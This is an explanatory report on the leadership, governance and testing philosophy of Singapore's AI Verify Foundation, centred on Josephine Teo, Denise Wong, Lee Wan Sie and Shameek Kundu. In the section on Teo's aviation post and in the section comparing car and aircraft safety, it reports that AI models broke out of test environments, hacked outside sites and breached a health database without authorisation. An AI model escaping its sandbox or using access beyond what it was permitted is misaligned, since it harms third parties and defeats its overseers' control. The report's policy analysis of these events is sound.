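# The leaders of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and their views on testing AI

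## Who leads the foundation and how it is tied to the Singapore government

The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit company in Singapore that develops open-source tools for testing artificial intelligence systems and encourages businesses to use them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates the country's communications and media sectors, owns it. In these technical tests, someone runs an AI system on chosen inputs and measures the outputs, rather than reviewing a company's documents and procedures. The aim is to give people other than the system's builder evidence they can rely on that it works as intended, which is called AI assurance.

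Four people have done the most to shape the foundation in public. Josephine Teo, a government minister, launched it in June 2023. Denise Wong and Lee Wan Sie are in charge of AI governance at IMDA. Shameek Kundu, a former chief data officer of a large bank, was the foundation's executive director from August 2024 until September 2025, and Lee has since taken over.

### From a governance framework to a foundation

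In 2019 the Singapore government published its Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary document on how companies should use AI responsibly. Companies that followed it still had no standard way to measure their systems against its principles. IMDA developed AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit, to provide one. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's privacy regulator, released it in May 2022 as a "minimum viable product" for an international pilot. They had first consulted companies including Google, Microsoft, Meta, DBS Bank, Singapore Airlines and Standard Chartered.

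The framework covers eleven principles, including fairness, explainability, robustness, accountability and human oversight, and sets testable criteria and a testing process for each. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* describes them as consistent with the frameworks of the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are widely used. The toolkit treats a model as a black box, so a tester needs only its inputs and outputs. A company can use the toolkit on its own system or bring in an outside tester.

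In June 2023 IMDA put the code on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and build on it. Teo announced the foundation's launch on 7 June at a technology conference in Singapore, arguing that government could not do the work alone, according to the launch release in AAP's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023).

A second toolkit, Project Moonshot, followed in May 2024. AI Verify's software tests conventional AI for fairness, explainability and robustness, whereas Moonshot tests applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a scoring rule, and red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully. To test factual accuracy in a Singaporean setting, one benchmark item gives the application a wrong description of nasi lemak, a local coconut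 rice dish, and asks whether it is true or false. IMDA's *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future* (2025), the agency's annual report for 2024/25, reports over 30,000 downloads of Moonshot. The figure shows interest in the software, but not how many companies ran a test with it or changed anything afterwards.

### Ownership, members and votes

AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* describes the foundation as a not-for-profit and a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA. According to company-register data in *AI VERIFY FOUNDATION LTD*, a page on the third-party business-rating site Scam.SG, it was registered on 31 May 2023, a week before its launch, as a public company limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shareholders, but its legal members pledge a sum towards its debts. The foundation's registered address is in Mapletree Business City, the office complex that also houses IMDA.

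Businesses join by contract as either premier or general members. The seven premier members at launch were IMDA itself, Aicadium, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce. Aicadium was the AI centre of Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, so two of the seven seats belonged in some sense to the state. IMDA said at launch, as TechNode Global reported, that these seven would guide the foundation's strategic directions and the development of the AI Verify roadmap. More than 60 general members joined at the start, and Wong said in July 2025 that the foundation had over 200 member companies. The AI Verify Foundation still listed the original seven premier members in December 2024, but its current list has nine, with Amazon's cloud business AWS, Dell and the testing firm Resaro added and Aicadium removed.

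Premier members can decide less than the launch statement suggests. The AI Verify Foundation's membership charter sets up a Governing Committee with one representative from each premier member. The representatives elect a chair, who may appoint additional non-voting committee members. There are nine premier members, including IMDA, and each has one vote. A quorum is two-thirds of their representatives, or six. Decisions need a simple majority, and the chair has a casting vote if the committee cannot resolve a tie.

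With those numbers, the companies could easily outvote the government. But the charter mostly limits the committee to "providing guidance" on strategy, product development and matters of contractual membership. The product roadmap is the only area where the charter also mentions setting the direction. According to a footnote, premier and general members are not members of the company under its constitution and have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives to such members. Six of the nine premier representatives can rewrite the charter, but the power to change the constitution and choose the board stays with the owner.

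The foundation publishes the charter on its website, but not the constitution or a list of directors. Scam.SG's free extract gives the number of officers, eight, but not their names. Singapore's company registry sells fuller records, which probably include the names.

Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at IMDA, has chaired the foundation's Governing Committee. She signed a memorandum as chair on 29 May 2024 with the president of MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons*. An undated official biography from Singapore International Cyber Week, SICW's *Speaker*, also calls her the foundation's chair and credits her with developing both AI Verify and Project Moonshot, while her own description in SUTD's *Dr ONG Chen Hui* is that she leads the engineering teams that develop products such as AI Verify.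 Before IMDA she worked at the security company Trustwave and at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation. Premier members elect the chair, so the companies accepted this arrangement, but it has given the agency that owns the foundation the casting vote in a tie.

### Posts and careers

Teo was Minister for Communications and Information at the launch, and became Minister for Digital Development and Information when the ministry changed its name in 2024. By July 2025 she was also in charge of cybersecurity and the Smart Nation Group, as Foo reported in *PDPC's Denise Wong on Building Trust in Singapore's Data and AI Future* (2025). She was still at the ministry in May 2026, when she announced that the foundation would accredit testing companies, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). IMDA comes under her ministry,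 and in 2024/25 one of the ministry's permanent secretaries, Chng Kai Fong, was deputy chairman of IMDA's board.

Wong is a lawyer by background. CPDP, a privacy conference, lists early posts as a clerk and assistant registrar at the Supreme Court, then as state counsel in the Attorney-General's Chambers. At IMDA she led the team behind the legal amendments on online harms, then set up the office that regulates social media platforms, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Denise WONG* (2025). She became deputy commissioner of the PDPC on 1 July 2023. On 1 April 2026 she became its commissioner while keeping her IMDA post, according to PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026).

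Her predecessors as commissioner were more senior. Lew Chuen Hong was both commissioner and IMDA's chief executive in 2024/25. Ng Cher Pong was commissioner by December 2025, judging by IMDA's *Data Innovation & Protection*. He also appears to have succeeded Lew as chief executive and to have held that post in October 2026. Wong's promotion therefore gave the privacy regulator's top job to the official who already oversaw AI policy.

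Kundu came from outside government. He spent over eleven years at Standard Chartered, seven of them as chief data officer, and then worked at TruEra, a Californian start-up that sold software for testing and monitoring AI. The trade site Shapefin's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer* dates his start at the foundation to August 2024. The OECD's biography, *Shameek Kundu*, and the event biographies in TechLaw.Fest's *Mr Shameek Kundu* and SCAI's *Shameek KUNDU* (2025) all give his title there as executive director, as does Business Wire's *H2O.ai collaborates with the AI Verify Foundation* (2024), which quotes him in October 2024. Public biographies and announcements do not make clear who ran the foundation day to day in its first fourteen months.

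He no longer has the job, and the OECD's biography of him is out of date. He became chief AI officer at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank on 23 September 2025, according to Shapefin, and CDO Magazine's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer* (2025) reported the move that October.

His successor appears to be Lee. OECD's *Wan Sie Lee*, an event biography from 2026, lists her as executive director of the foundation, cluster director for AI governance and safety at IMDA, and head for policy at Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a public body for AI safety research. It is the only source for her foundation post and gives no starting date, so that post is less certain than her IMDA one, which the Singapore Government Directory's *AI Governance & Safety* also listed in June 2026. She was previously a director for AI and data under several titles, including Director for Data-Driven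 Tech, which TechLaw.Fest's *Ms Lee Wan Sie* used in 2024.

| Person | Posts connected with the foundation | Earlier career | Latest dated evidence of current post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josephine Teo | Minister for Communications and Information at the launch in 2023; Minister for Digital Development and Information since 2024 | Minister for Manpower, 2018–2021 | May 2026 (GovInsider) |
| Denise Wong | IMDA assistant chief executive, Data Innovation and Protection; PDPC deputy commissioner from July 2023, commissioner from April 2026 | Courts; Attorney-General's Chambers; online-harms regulation at IMDA | April 2026 (PDPC); interview as commissioner, August 2026 |
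| Lee Wan Sie | IMDA director for trusted AI and data, then data-driven tech, then cluster director for AI governance and safety; policy head, AI Safety Institute; executive director of the foundation | Public-sector technology and digital-economy strategy | June 2026 for IMDA (Singapore Government Directory); 2026 for the foundation (OECD) |
| Shameek Kundu | Executive director of the foundation, August 2024 to September 2025 | McKinsey; Standard Chartered; TruEra | Left for Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, September 2025 (Shapefin) |

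The August 2026 interview with Wong is DPEX Network's *PDPC Commissioner Denise Wong on Governing Agentic AI* (2026).

### A neutral platform with a regulator as its owner

One of the foundation's three stated missions is to provide a "neutral platform" on which organisations can work together on testing and governing AI. The claim to neutrality is fairly convincing as it applies to relations between companies. Google and Resaro each have one vote, and the open licence lets a competitor or a foreign government take and alter the code without asking IMDA.

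It is much harder for the foundation to claim neutrality between companies and the state. IMDA regulates some of the firms that sit on the committee. Its annual report describes an Online Safety Report on how well the major social media services, including Google's YouTube, deal with harmful content. While Lew was IMDA's chief executive, he also headed the office that administers Singapore's law against online falsehoods. Wong now oversees national AI governance policy and every enforcement decision of the privacy regulator. A company that shares an embarrassing test result with the foundation therefore has reason to wonder whether regulators will learn of it.

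The foundation has partly anticipated that worry. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox matches companies with outside testers. Other Singapore regulators may take part, at least as observers, but a participant can keep them out. Wong seems to see little conflict between regulating and promoting. In MLex's *Singapore's AI ambitions are reshaping role of its privacy regulator*, she said of the balance between privacy and AI ambitions, "I don't really see it as needing to balance."

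There is also an argument for keeping the foundation close to the government. A test is more useful to a company if regulators accept the result, and a body inside government is well placed to learn what they will accept. For example, in April 2025 AI Verify absorbed Veritas, a toolkit for financial firms, so that those firms could cover the testing requirements of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator. So far this benefit is limited. The foundation tells sandbox participants that regulators who take part are not expected, at this stage, to offer any regulatory certainty.

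The change of executive director makes the problem more serious. Kundu worked for a government subsidiary, and the OECD listed him under "Government", but he did not run IMDA's AI policy. Lee does, and her Singapore FinTech Festival biography, *Lee Wan Sie*, lists developing AI regulatory policies among her duties. If the OECD's account of her posts is right, the same official now helps write Singapore's AI rules and manages the platform that is supposed to be neutral ground for companies.

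The companies also influence the state. Staff of Microsoft, Google, IBM and Salesforce, all premier members, sat on the government's advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data in 2024/25. Commercial testers have had a seat on the Governing Committee from the beginning. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Aicadium committed at the launch to developing third-party test labs. Resaro, which sells testing, is a premier member of the foundation, which now accredits testing firms. The charter makes the committee's proceedings confidential unless the committee waives the rule, so outsiders cannot tell how it handles such conflicts of interest or whether the companies have ever outvoted IMDA.

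## Josephine Teo's case for testing as a basis for trust

Teo supports testing largely as a way to get people to use AI. She argues that people and businesses rely on a technology only if they trust it, and that they have reason to trust it only if it has safeguards and somebody can show that the safeguards work. Tests supply part of the evidence, so in her view a government that wants companies to adopt AI should help develop them. Teo developed this argument piece by piece in speeches, interviews and posts between 2022 and 2026, and supported it with comparisons to cars and later to aircraft.

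### Trust and the road comparison, 2022–2023

Teo introduced AI Verify at Davos in May 2022 and explained it a week later at a conference in Singapore. She argued in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference* (2022) that people lose trust in digital services that lack security, and that people and businesses then use them less. AI has the further problem that even knowledgeable engineers often cannot see how an application reaches its results. She gave the example of a model that is biased against some groups because its training data do not represent the population. She expected trust in the technology to erode if nobody dealt with such biases.

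Teo presented AI Verify as a tool for "voluntary self-assessment". Companies would use tests and audits to show that their systems met "performance benchmarks they have declared". They therefore chose the standard as well as running the test. A good result could show that a company had described its system honestly, but not that the system was good enough. Teo hoped to address this later, saying that as more companies used the toolkit, they could help to develop benchmarks for acceptable performance.

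In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, given at the foundation's launch on 7 June 2023, Teo (2023) said that a strong desire for safety need not get in the way of innovation. She said that brakes, speed limits, seatbelts and airbags "can promote confidence among road users", and that safety mechanisms and shared standards would do the same for AI. But she added that effective safeguards "will take time and good research to discover".

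That admission helps explain why she wanted companies and researchers in the foundation, because a government that does not yet know which safeguards work can hardly specify them by itself. Teo invited system developers, solution providers and researchers to use AI Verify and contribute to it, and expected that "crowding-in their expertise" would produce new and better testing tools.

The comparison doesn't include testing. Brakes, seatbelts and airbags protect people directly, and speed limits are laws. AI Verify is more like a crash test, which measures how a car performs but improves safety only if someone acts on the result.

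### Laws, research and practical tools, 2024–2025

Teo gave her fullest account of policy on 31 May 2024, in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* (Teo, 2024). She divided Singapore's approach into three sets of tools: laws and regulations, research into risks and how to reduce them, and practical guidance for organisations that use AI. Testing is part of the last two. The Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre that the government had just designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute, studies how to evaluate AI systems. AI Verify and Project Moonshot, which she launched in the same speech, provide tests for companies to use.

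She said Singapore had no "overarching AI law" and no immediate plans for one. Existing laws already covered some of the harms. The government can order a correction to false news whether or not AI produced it, and fair-employment rules hold employers responsible for biased hiring, whether by a person or a program. In other cases, updating an old law was more efficient, as when Parliament made it an offence to threaten to distribute intimate images, even fake ones.

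She then conceded that punishing harm is easier than preventing it, and returned to the example of roads. When manufacturers first sold cars to the masses, she said, people did not understand all the risks or know which measures would reduce them. Finding and validating those measures for AI would take persistence, but would give the country "a much stronger basis for new laws and regulations". So in 2024 Teo was presenting research and testing as a way to produce evidence on which Parliament could later legislate, not as a permanent substitute for law.

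Teo called AI Verify "by no means a perfect tool" but said it filled a gap between worrying and doing something. She was less careful when describing XOPA.ai, a Singapore start-up that sells software for choosing job applicants. She said the company used AI Verify for fairness checks and to ensure that its systems were "free from bias". No fairness test can establish that, because it can only compare chosen groups, on chosen data, by a chosen measure.

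On 4 June, the Business Times published *Shaping robust governance of AI* (2024), an opinion piece with much of the same wording. A note at the end names the minister as the writer and describes the text as an abridged version of her keynote, so it is not a separate statement of her views. The abridged version leaves out her remarks about early cars and her hope for better-founded laws. Someone who read only the newspaper would have thought her less open to future legislation than her conference audience did.

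She said little about testing itself in her next two major interviews. In *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at Financial Times Future of AI Summit*, Teo (2024) again preferred laws that apply whatever the technology, with additions where AI creates a new problem. One such addition was the ban on deepfakes of election candidates, which Parliament had passed the month before. She admitted that the government did not know "for a fact" that its guardrails would be adequate. She said officials had to use AI widely themselves to learn which guardrails were useful, and more than 65,000 of them were already using a secure version of generative AI.

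In March 2025, Teo said in *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at CNBC Converge Live 2025* that the government preferred to see how risks materialised and then pass targeted laws quickly, even if the result looked like a patchwork. She said citizens needed assurance that organisations were introducing AI responsibly and safely. She also used Singapore's airport to make an economic point, saying the country had built a major air hub without owning any aircraft technology and could likewise build an AI industry without developing the most advanced models.

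Some evidence in these speeches and interviews doesn't fit the first step of Teo's argument, that people must trust a technology before they will rely on it. In the CNBC interview, she said companies had told her that AI was too expensive, and that they became more enthusiastic when the Chinese developer DeepSeek lowered the cost. The 65,000 officials also didn't wait for a mature system of assurance. But in the 2024 keynote, she said many employers were avoiding AI in recruitment, mostly because they feared biased results. Distrust seems to hold companies back where a mistake would seriously wrong someone, while price matters more elsewhere. If so, better testing would increase overall adoption less than Teo suggests, but could increase it considerably for high-stakes uses.

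### AI agents and outside testers, February 2026

By 2026 Teo was worried about AI agents, systems that take actions to carry out tasks with little human supervision. On 20 February, she addressed a session run by the non-profit Partnership on AI at the AI summit in India. Teo (2026), in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Preparing to Monitor the Impacts*, said that agents' autonomy makes them useful but also makes a malfunction more dangerous, because nobody may be watching. She called for a shift from "reactive regulation" to "proactive preparation". This was a change from the year before, when she had described waiting to see how risks materialised.

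Teo wanted an "assurance ecosystem" with at least three components. The first was testing, which for agents has to cover intermediate steps as well as the final output, including how a system reasons and how several agents work together. The second was standards, so that users would know a system had met expectations. The third was a supply of outside testers and auditors, because a company's claim that its agent is safe is not the same as having "someone attest to the safety of it". The session's moderator, Madhu Srikumar, made the same point using the example of a building inspector who does not take the builder's word, according to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026).

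In 2022 Teo had described AI Verify as a way for companies to assess themselves. Now she considered self-assessment insufficient, at least for agents. She still appealed to commercial interest, telling companies to think of strong assurance as a competitive advantage rather than an unwelcome requirement. But assurance gives a careful company an advantage only if customers can tell a demanding test from an easy one. They need the standards to do that, and Teo said it was still "very early days" for those.

 

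On a panel the same day, Teo used the airport as a comparison for AI safety (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026). Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, she explained, but it has to care how aircraft are built and maintained and how air traffic is managed, because millions of people pass through its airport. She also said that if IKEA has tested a couch with perhaps 25,000 jumps, parents need not worry when their children jump on it. AI users cannot impose their own safety conditions, she said, so policymakers must decide which requirements to make mandatory and where industry arrangements, such as insurance, would work better.

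Teo did not make everything mandatory because she thought badly targeted rules could give citizens "a false promise" that the government had protected them. When the right response was clear, she wanted to move fast, and she cited a 2025 law that obliges online services to remove harmful images once someone notifies them. Her argument about false promises is reasonable, but it also applies to tests, because a company that advertises a good score on a weak test makes a false promise too. Teo accepted that the tools had shortcomings and thought it more pragmatic to improve them than to have none.

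### The civil aviation post of September 2026

Teo developed the aviation comparison in a LinkedIn post on 17 September 2026, during an argument about whether to slow AI down. Lee Li Ying (2026) reported in the Straits Times article *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that five days before her post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a 3,800-word essay urging AI companies to advance their models more slowly. He warned that within six to twelve months agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a slowdown, while President Trump rejected the idea. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

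Three AI companies had also reported security incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Meta reported in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems, and in September Anthropic disclosed four cases of unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests.

Teo began with air travellers, who expect to arrive safely. She wrote that this takes a "tremendous amount of effort", from building and servicing aircraft to managing airports and airspace, and that there are "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations to keep us safe", according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). People also expect aviation companies to train their staff properly and apply safeguards consistently. She argued that without such assurances,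 passengers and crew would refuse to board, and the industry could not have developed as it did. She wrote, "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI."

She said that for Singapore this meant building safeguards while adopting AI. The country would develop ways to test and assure AI systems, strengthen its ability to evaluate advanced models, and give organisations practical guidance. She named AI Verify, the AI Safety Institute and the government's model governance frameworks as examples, and added that Singapore would work with other countries because none could deal with AI safety alone. She said that as AI grew more capable, "its safeguards must keep pace". That leaves open what should happen if they do not, which was what Amodei and the others were arguing about.

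Two headlines went further than Teo did. The Straits Times wrote of "aviation-style safety regulations" and AsiaOne of Teo mooting "AI safety regulation", whereas CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026) kept to "safeguards". Teo did use the word "regulations", but about aviation. A similar set-up for AI would presumably include some binding rules, since aviation's does. But she announced no bill and gave no date, and the work she listed consisted of testing, technical capability, guidance and cooperation.

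### How well the comparisons hold

Teo says people bought cars before anyone understood all the risks, and the safeguards came later, but they would not have boarded aircraft without assurances. Comparing AI to cars implies that adoption can run ahead of safety, with some accidents as a result, while comparing it to aircraft implies that weak assurance is a reason to delay adoption. Her policy of building safeguards alongside adoption seems to me closer to the history of the car, even though she now prefers to talk about aircraft.

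Singapore's AI testing also lacks most of what makes car and aircraft safety systems effective. A manufacturer cannot lawfully sell a car or an airliner that fails mandatory safety standards, but a company in Singapore can release an AI application without testing it with AI Verify or Moonshot. In April 2026, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a government agency that supports businesses, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, AsiaOne reported. Common methods would make results easier to compare, but they would not require anyone to test.

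Teo's list also has no equivalent of an air accident investigator, who can examine a failure independently of the company involved. In the 2026 incidents, the public depended heavily on the developers' own disclosures. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) describes some exceptions. Australia's prime minister revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a health database in June, and the research firm Transluce found that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). The pilot would help countries learn from each other's failures, but through reports rather than independent investigations.

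The greatest difficulty is that engineers know much more about how cars and aircraft fail than about how AI agents fail. IKEA can test a couch with 25,000 jumps because it knows what children do to couches. Teo said in July 2026 that the errors and risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). She expected it to take "quite a long time" before people appreciated the range of problems, according to Fintech News Singapore. Tests can still find faults in agents, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a couch. Several of the year's incidents also happened during tests, a problem that engineers don't have when they crash-test cars.

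### What changed by late 2026

In posts on 2 October, Teo said that observing, testing and evaluating powerful models provided "essential evidence" for deciding on safeguards and "the limits to set for AI systems", Chee reported. She now wanted tests to help the government decide what AI should not do, as well as to give people confidence in AI, which had been her main aim for testing in 2022.

She had also become less satisfied with the developers. In 2024 she commended companies that trained their models to avoid harmful content, citing Anthropic as an example. In October 2026 she said that developers' safeguards were important but insufficient, because malicious users could download openly available models and run them independently. Voluntary testing does little to stop such users, who have no reason to take part. Teo proposed several layers of defence, including stronger cybersecurity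 and human oversight that increases with the potential impact of an AI system's actions.

Some of the assurance ecosystem she had described in February was taking shape. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that IMDA announced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms on 14 October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reported that the guide covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. The guide therefore follows her advice to examine more than the final output.

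The government was also studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, Teo said in October, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Singapore was bolder abroad, with foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan proposing a UN framework convention on AI safety in September, though he said it was too late to ask for a pause (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports his own version of the road comparison, in which a fast car needs brakes, seat belts and rules of the road.

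In Singapore, testing remained voluntary, and Teo's explanation had hardly changed either. In 2023 she said safeguards would take "time and good research", and in September 2026 she said they still needed "more research and testing". She may well be right, but she has not said how much evidence would justify a law. In May 2026 the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn its voluntary framework for agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. Teo's ministry did not say what would prompt this, but said it would keep monitoring how each sector used agents and adjust the framework as necessary (MDDI, 2026). On 4 November her colleague Jasmin Lau told Parliament that Singapore was still working with industry, regulators and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

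## Denise Wong and Lee Wan Sie on voluntary testing and regulation

Like their minister, the two officials believe Singapore should learn how to test AI before it writes general rules for it. In June 2023, the month the foundation launched, Lee told CNBC that Singapore was "currently not looking at regulating AI". The word "currently" left room for a later change. She must have meant a law written specifically for AI, since Singapore's privacy and broadcasting laws already covered some uses of it.

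On a panel with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, Teo gave the main reason for waiting to make rules. The investment agency EDB reported her as saying that making rules "without understanding how the technology actually works" would put the government in a very difficult position. Smith praised Singapore for releasing an early product and collecting feedback on possible standards instead of starting with law. Microsoft is a premier member of the foundation and has an obvious interest in light regulation, but his description of the method was accurate.

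In July 2023 the MP Tin Pei Ling asked whether the government would study setting up a new body to regulate AI. Teo's ministry, then known as MCI, described its approach as practical and stressed what AI could do for the economy and society (MCI, 2023).

### Wong's order of work

Wong has since given the fullest explanation of how testing and law fit together. In her July 2025 interview with Foo, she said Singapore's philosophy was "just the right amount of guardrails for maximal innovation". The aim is for companies to have the confidence to innovate and for the public to have the confidence to use what they make. Under this philosophy, the government chooses guardrails to maximise innovation. Wong did not say how it would know if it had set too few.

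Wong said IMDA first published a governance framework for generative AI, which sets out the main ethical and governance issues. Companies then asked what the framework meant for "actually testing AI systems", so IMDA and the foundation produced testing guidance and ran a pilot on real applications. She called frameworks and tests "initial building blocks" that would let people agree on what good looks like.

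It isn't obvious who is supposed to decide what counts as good. In *Keynote Address by Deputy Commissioner, Denise Wong, at IAPP Asia 2025*, a speech to privacy professionals the same month, Wong (2025) said regulators help companies "by setting clear expectations of what 'good' looks like". In the interview, she spoke of reaching a consensus and explained that IMDA goes through drafts with industry before it publishes anything. Allen, of Singapore Management University, also describes consensus-building as a characteristic of Singapore's approach. Consulting companies makes it more likely that they can carry out a test, but it also gives them a say in how hard the test is.

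Foo asked whether Singapore might move towards more prescriptive rules for high-risk uses, as in the EU's AI Act, which sets legal requirements for such systems. Wong did not commit either way. She repeated that frameworks and testing come first, and said the government meanwhile passes "proportionate and targeted legislation to deal with the worst of harms or pressing concerns".

Her example was the 2024 law against deepfakes of election candidates, which she called time-bound because it deals with a problem that arises during elections. The law suits her argument well because the harm is easy to describe and the period is short, but it bans a kind of content and does not require anyone to test an AI system. It also doesn't seem to have depended on the foundation's work, since Parliament did not need a benchmark to decide that voters should not see faked footage of a candidate. The example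 shows that Singapore will legislate quickly against a specific harm, but not that voluntary testing leads to better laws, which is the part of the argument that matters most for the foundation.

Wong does not oppose regulation in general. Besides her earlier work on online harms, she oversaw teams that regulated misinformation and telephone scams, according to SCAI. She told Foo that the foundation's Project Moonshot was "not perfect" but gave developers a reference for testing their own systems. Such a reference helps developers who want to find faults, but a regulator who wanted to forbid the release of systems that failed would need a firmer standard with an agreed pass mark.

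### How a mapping works

Companies that sell in several countries face a growing number of AI frameworks, and Wong's answer is to map AI Verify to the others. A mapping, or "crosswalk", is a table that places each requirement in one framework next to similar requirements in another. Wong said IMDA had mapped AI Verify to three frameworks: the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI; and the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers describe how they handle risks.

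IMDA and NIST published the first of these in October 2023. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* calls it the first such joint exercise either government had completed with another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the other's criteria. A second, which NIST (2025) dates to May 2025, covers NIST's additional guidance on generative AI.

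For example, the first row of the 2023 document covers NIST's requirement GOVERN 1, that an organisation's policies and procedures for managing AI risks be "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". NIST (2023) matches it to 17 entries in AI Verify under nine headings, including three on fairness, three on security and one on human oversight.

Suppose a bank has used AI Verify on a system that assesses loan applications, and has collected its fairness procedures as evidence for entry 7.2. An American client then asks how the bank meets the NIST framework. The bank sees in the mapping that 7.2 falls under GOVERN 1 and reuses the same documents as part of its answer. It still has to look at the other 16 entries and at any part of NIST's requirement that the entries don't cover.

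A separate mapping, from NIST's framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, breaks GOVERN 1 into smaller parts. In two of its rows, the NIST and ISO/IEC items match only loosely.

| NIST requirement | Matched framework | Matched entries |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1: effective policies and procedures for AI risks | AI Verify | 17 entries under nine headings, such as fairness 7.2, 7.7 and 7.8 |
| GOVERN 1.6: an inventory of AI systems, with resources set by risk | ISO/IEC 42001 | Five entries on documentation, data, tools, computing and staff |
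| GOVERN 1.7: procedures for shutting AI systems down safely | ISO/IEC 42001 | One entry, on operating and monitoring an AI system |

NIST places the requirement for a safe shutdown next to an entry on operation and monitoring. The two are related, but a company could keep excellent monitoring records and have no plan for retiring the system. Someone therefore has to check the evidence against the wording of each requirement rather than rely on the mapping.

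Wong claimed only that a company using AI Verify would "most likely be aligned" with the other frameworks, which lowers its costs. That claim is reasonable, but it does not cover the quality of the evidence. A company can have a policy that nobody follows, or excellent documents for a system that performs badly in tests. NIST does not vouch for the companies either. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, its staff review each submitted mapping before posting it, for example to check that it does not advertise a product.

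The AI Verify Foundation went a little further than Wong when it said the 2025 mapping would help businesses in both countries "meet their AI safety obligations". NIST's framework and AI Verify are both voluntary, so for most companies these are obligations to customers or to their own boards. The mapping saves a company work only if customers or others ask it for evidence, because otherwise it would not need to produce any.

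### Joint testing and the Singapore Consensus

Two countries can agree on a list of requirements and still get different results when they test the same model. So Singapore has also worked with other governments on test methods, mostly through the international network of AI safety institutes. Wong has been co-director of Singapore's institute, according to Asia Tech x Singapore, and Lee has been its head of policy.

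Late in 2024 Singapore led a pilot joint testing exercise with the US and Britain. Wong told Roy Choudhury, in the interview *Denise Wong, Assistant Chief Executive and Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*, that the exercise was meant to try out methods and agree on good practice for testing models. The network had ten members at the time, and by July 2025 Singapore and Japan were jointly leading its work on technical testing. This is unusual influence for a small country, and Wong said she constantly marvelled at how large a footprint a small team could have.

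IMDA also ran a regional exercise in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. More than 350 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries tried to draw out cultural stereotypes from four language models, in English and regional languages, according to IMDA's *AI Verify*. The models included Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and SEA-LION, which Singapore built for South-East Asian languages. A test designed in one country and one language can easily miss an insult that only a local would recognise, so international participation here improves the test as well as making its results easier to compare.

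In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 AI scientists and other experts alongside a large machine-learning conference in the city. Wong and Lee both contributed. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides the field into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Wong said Singapore acted "simply" as a convener and neutral platform.

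The document is an agreement about what to study and does not bind governments or companies. It still supports Wong and Lee's case for caution, because the scientists treated risk assessment as an unsolved research problem. If experts don't yet know how to measure some dangers, a law requiring companies to measure them would produce a lot of paperwork without making AI much safer. That uncertainty also weakens the case for relying on tests, whether they are voluntary or required by law.

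### The companies that do not volunteer

A company that expects a bad result can skip a voluntary test. If it takes the test and fails, it can keep the result private and release the product anyway. Voluntary testing therefore tends to reach the more careful companies, which probably need it least.

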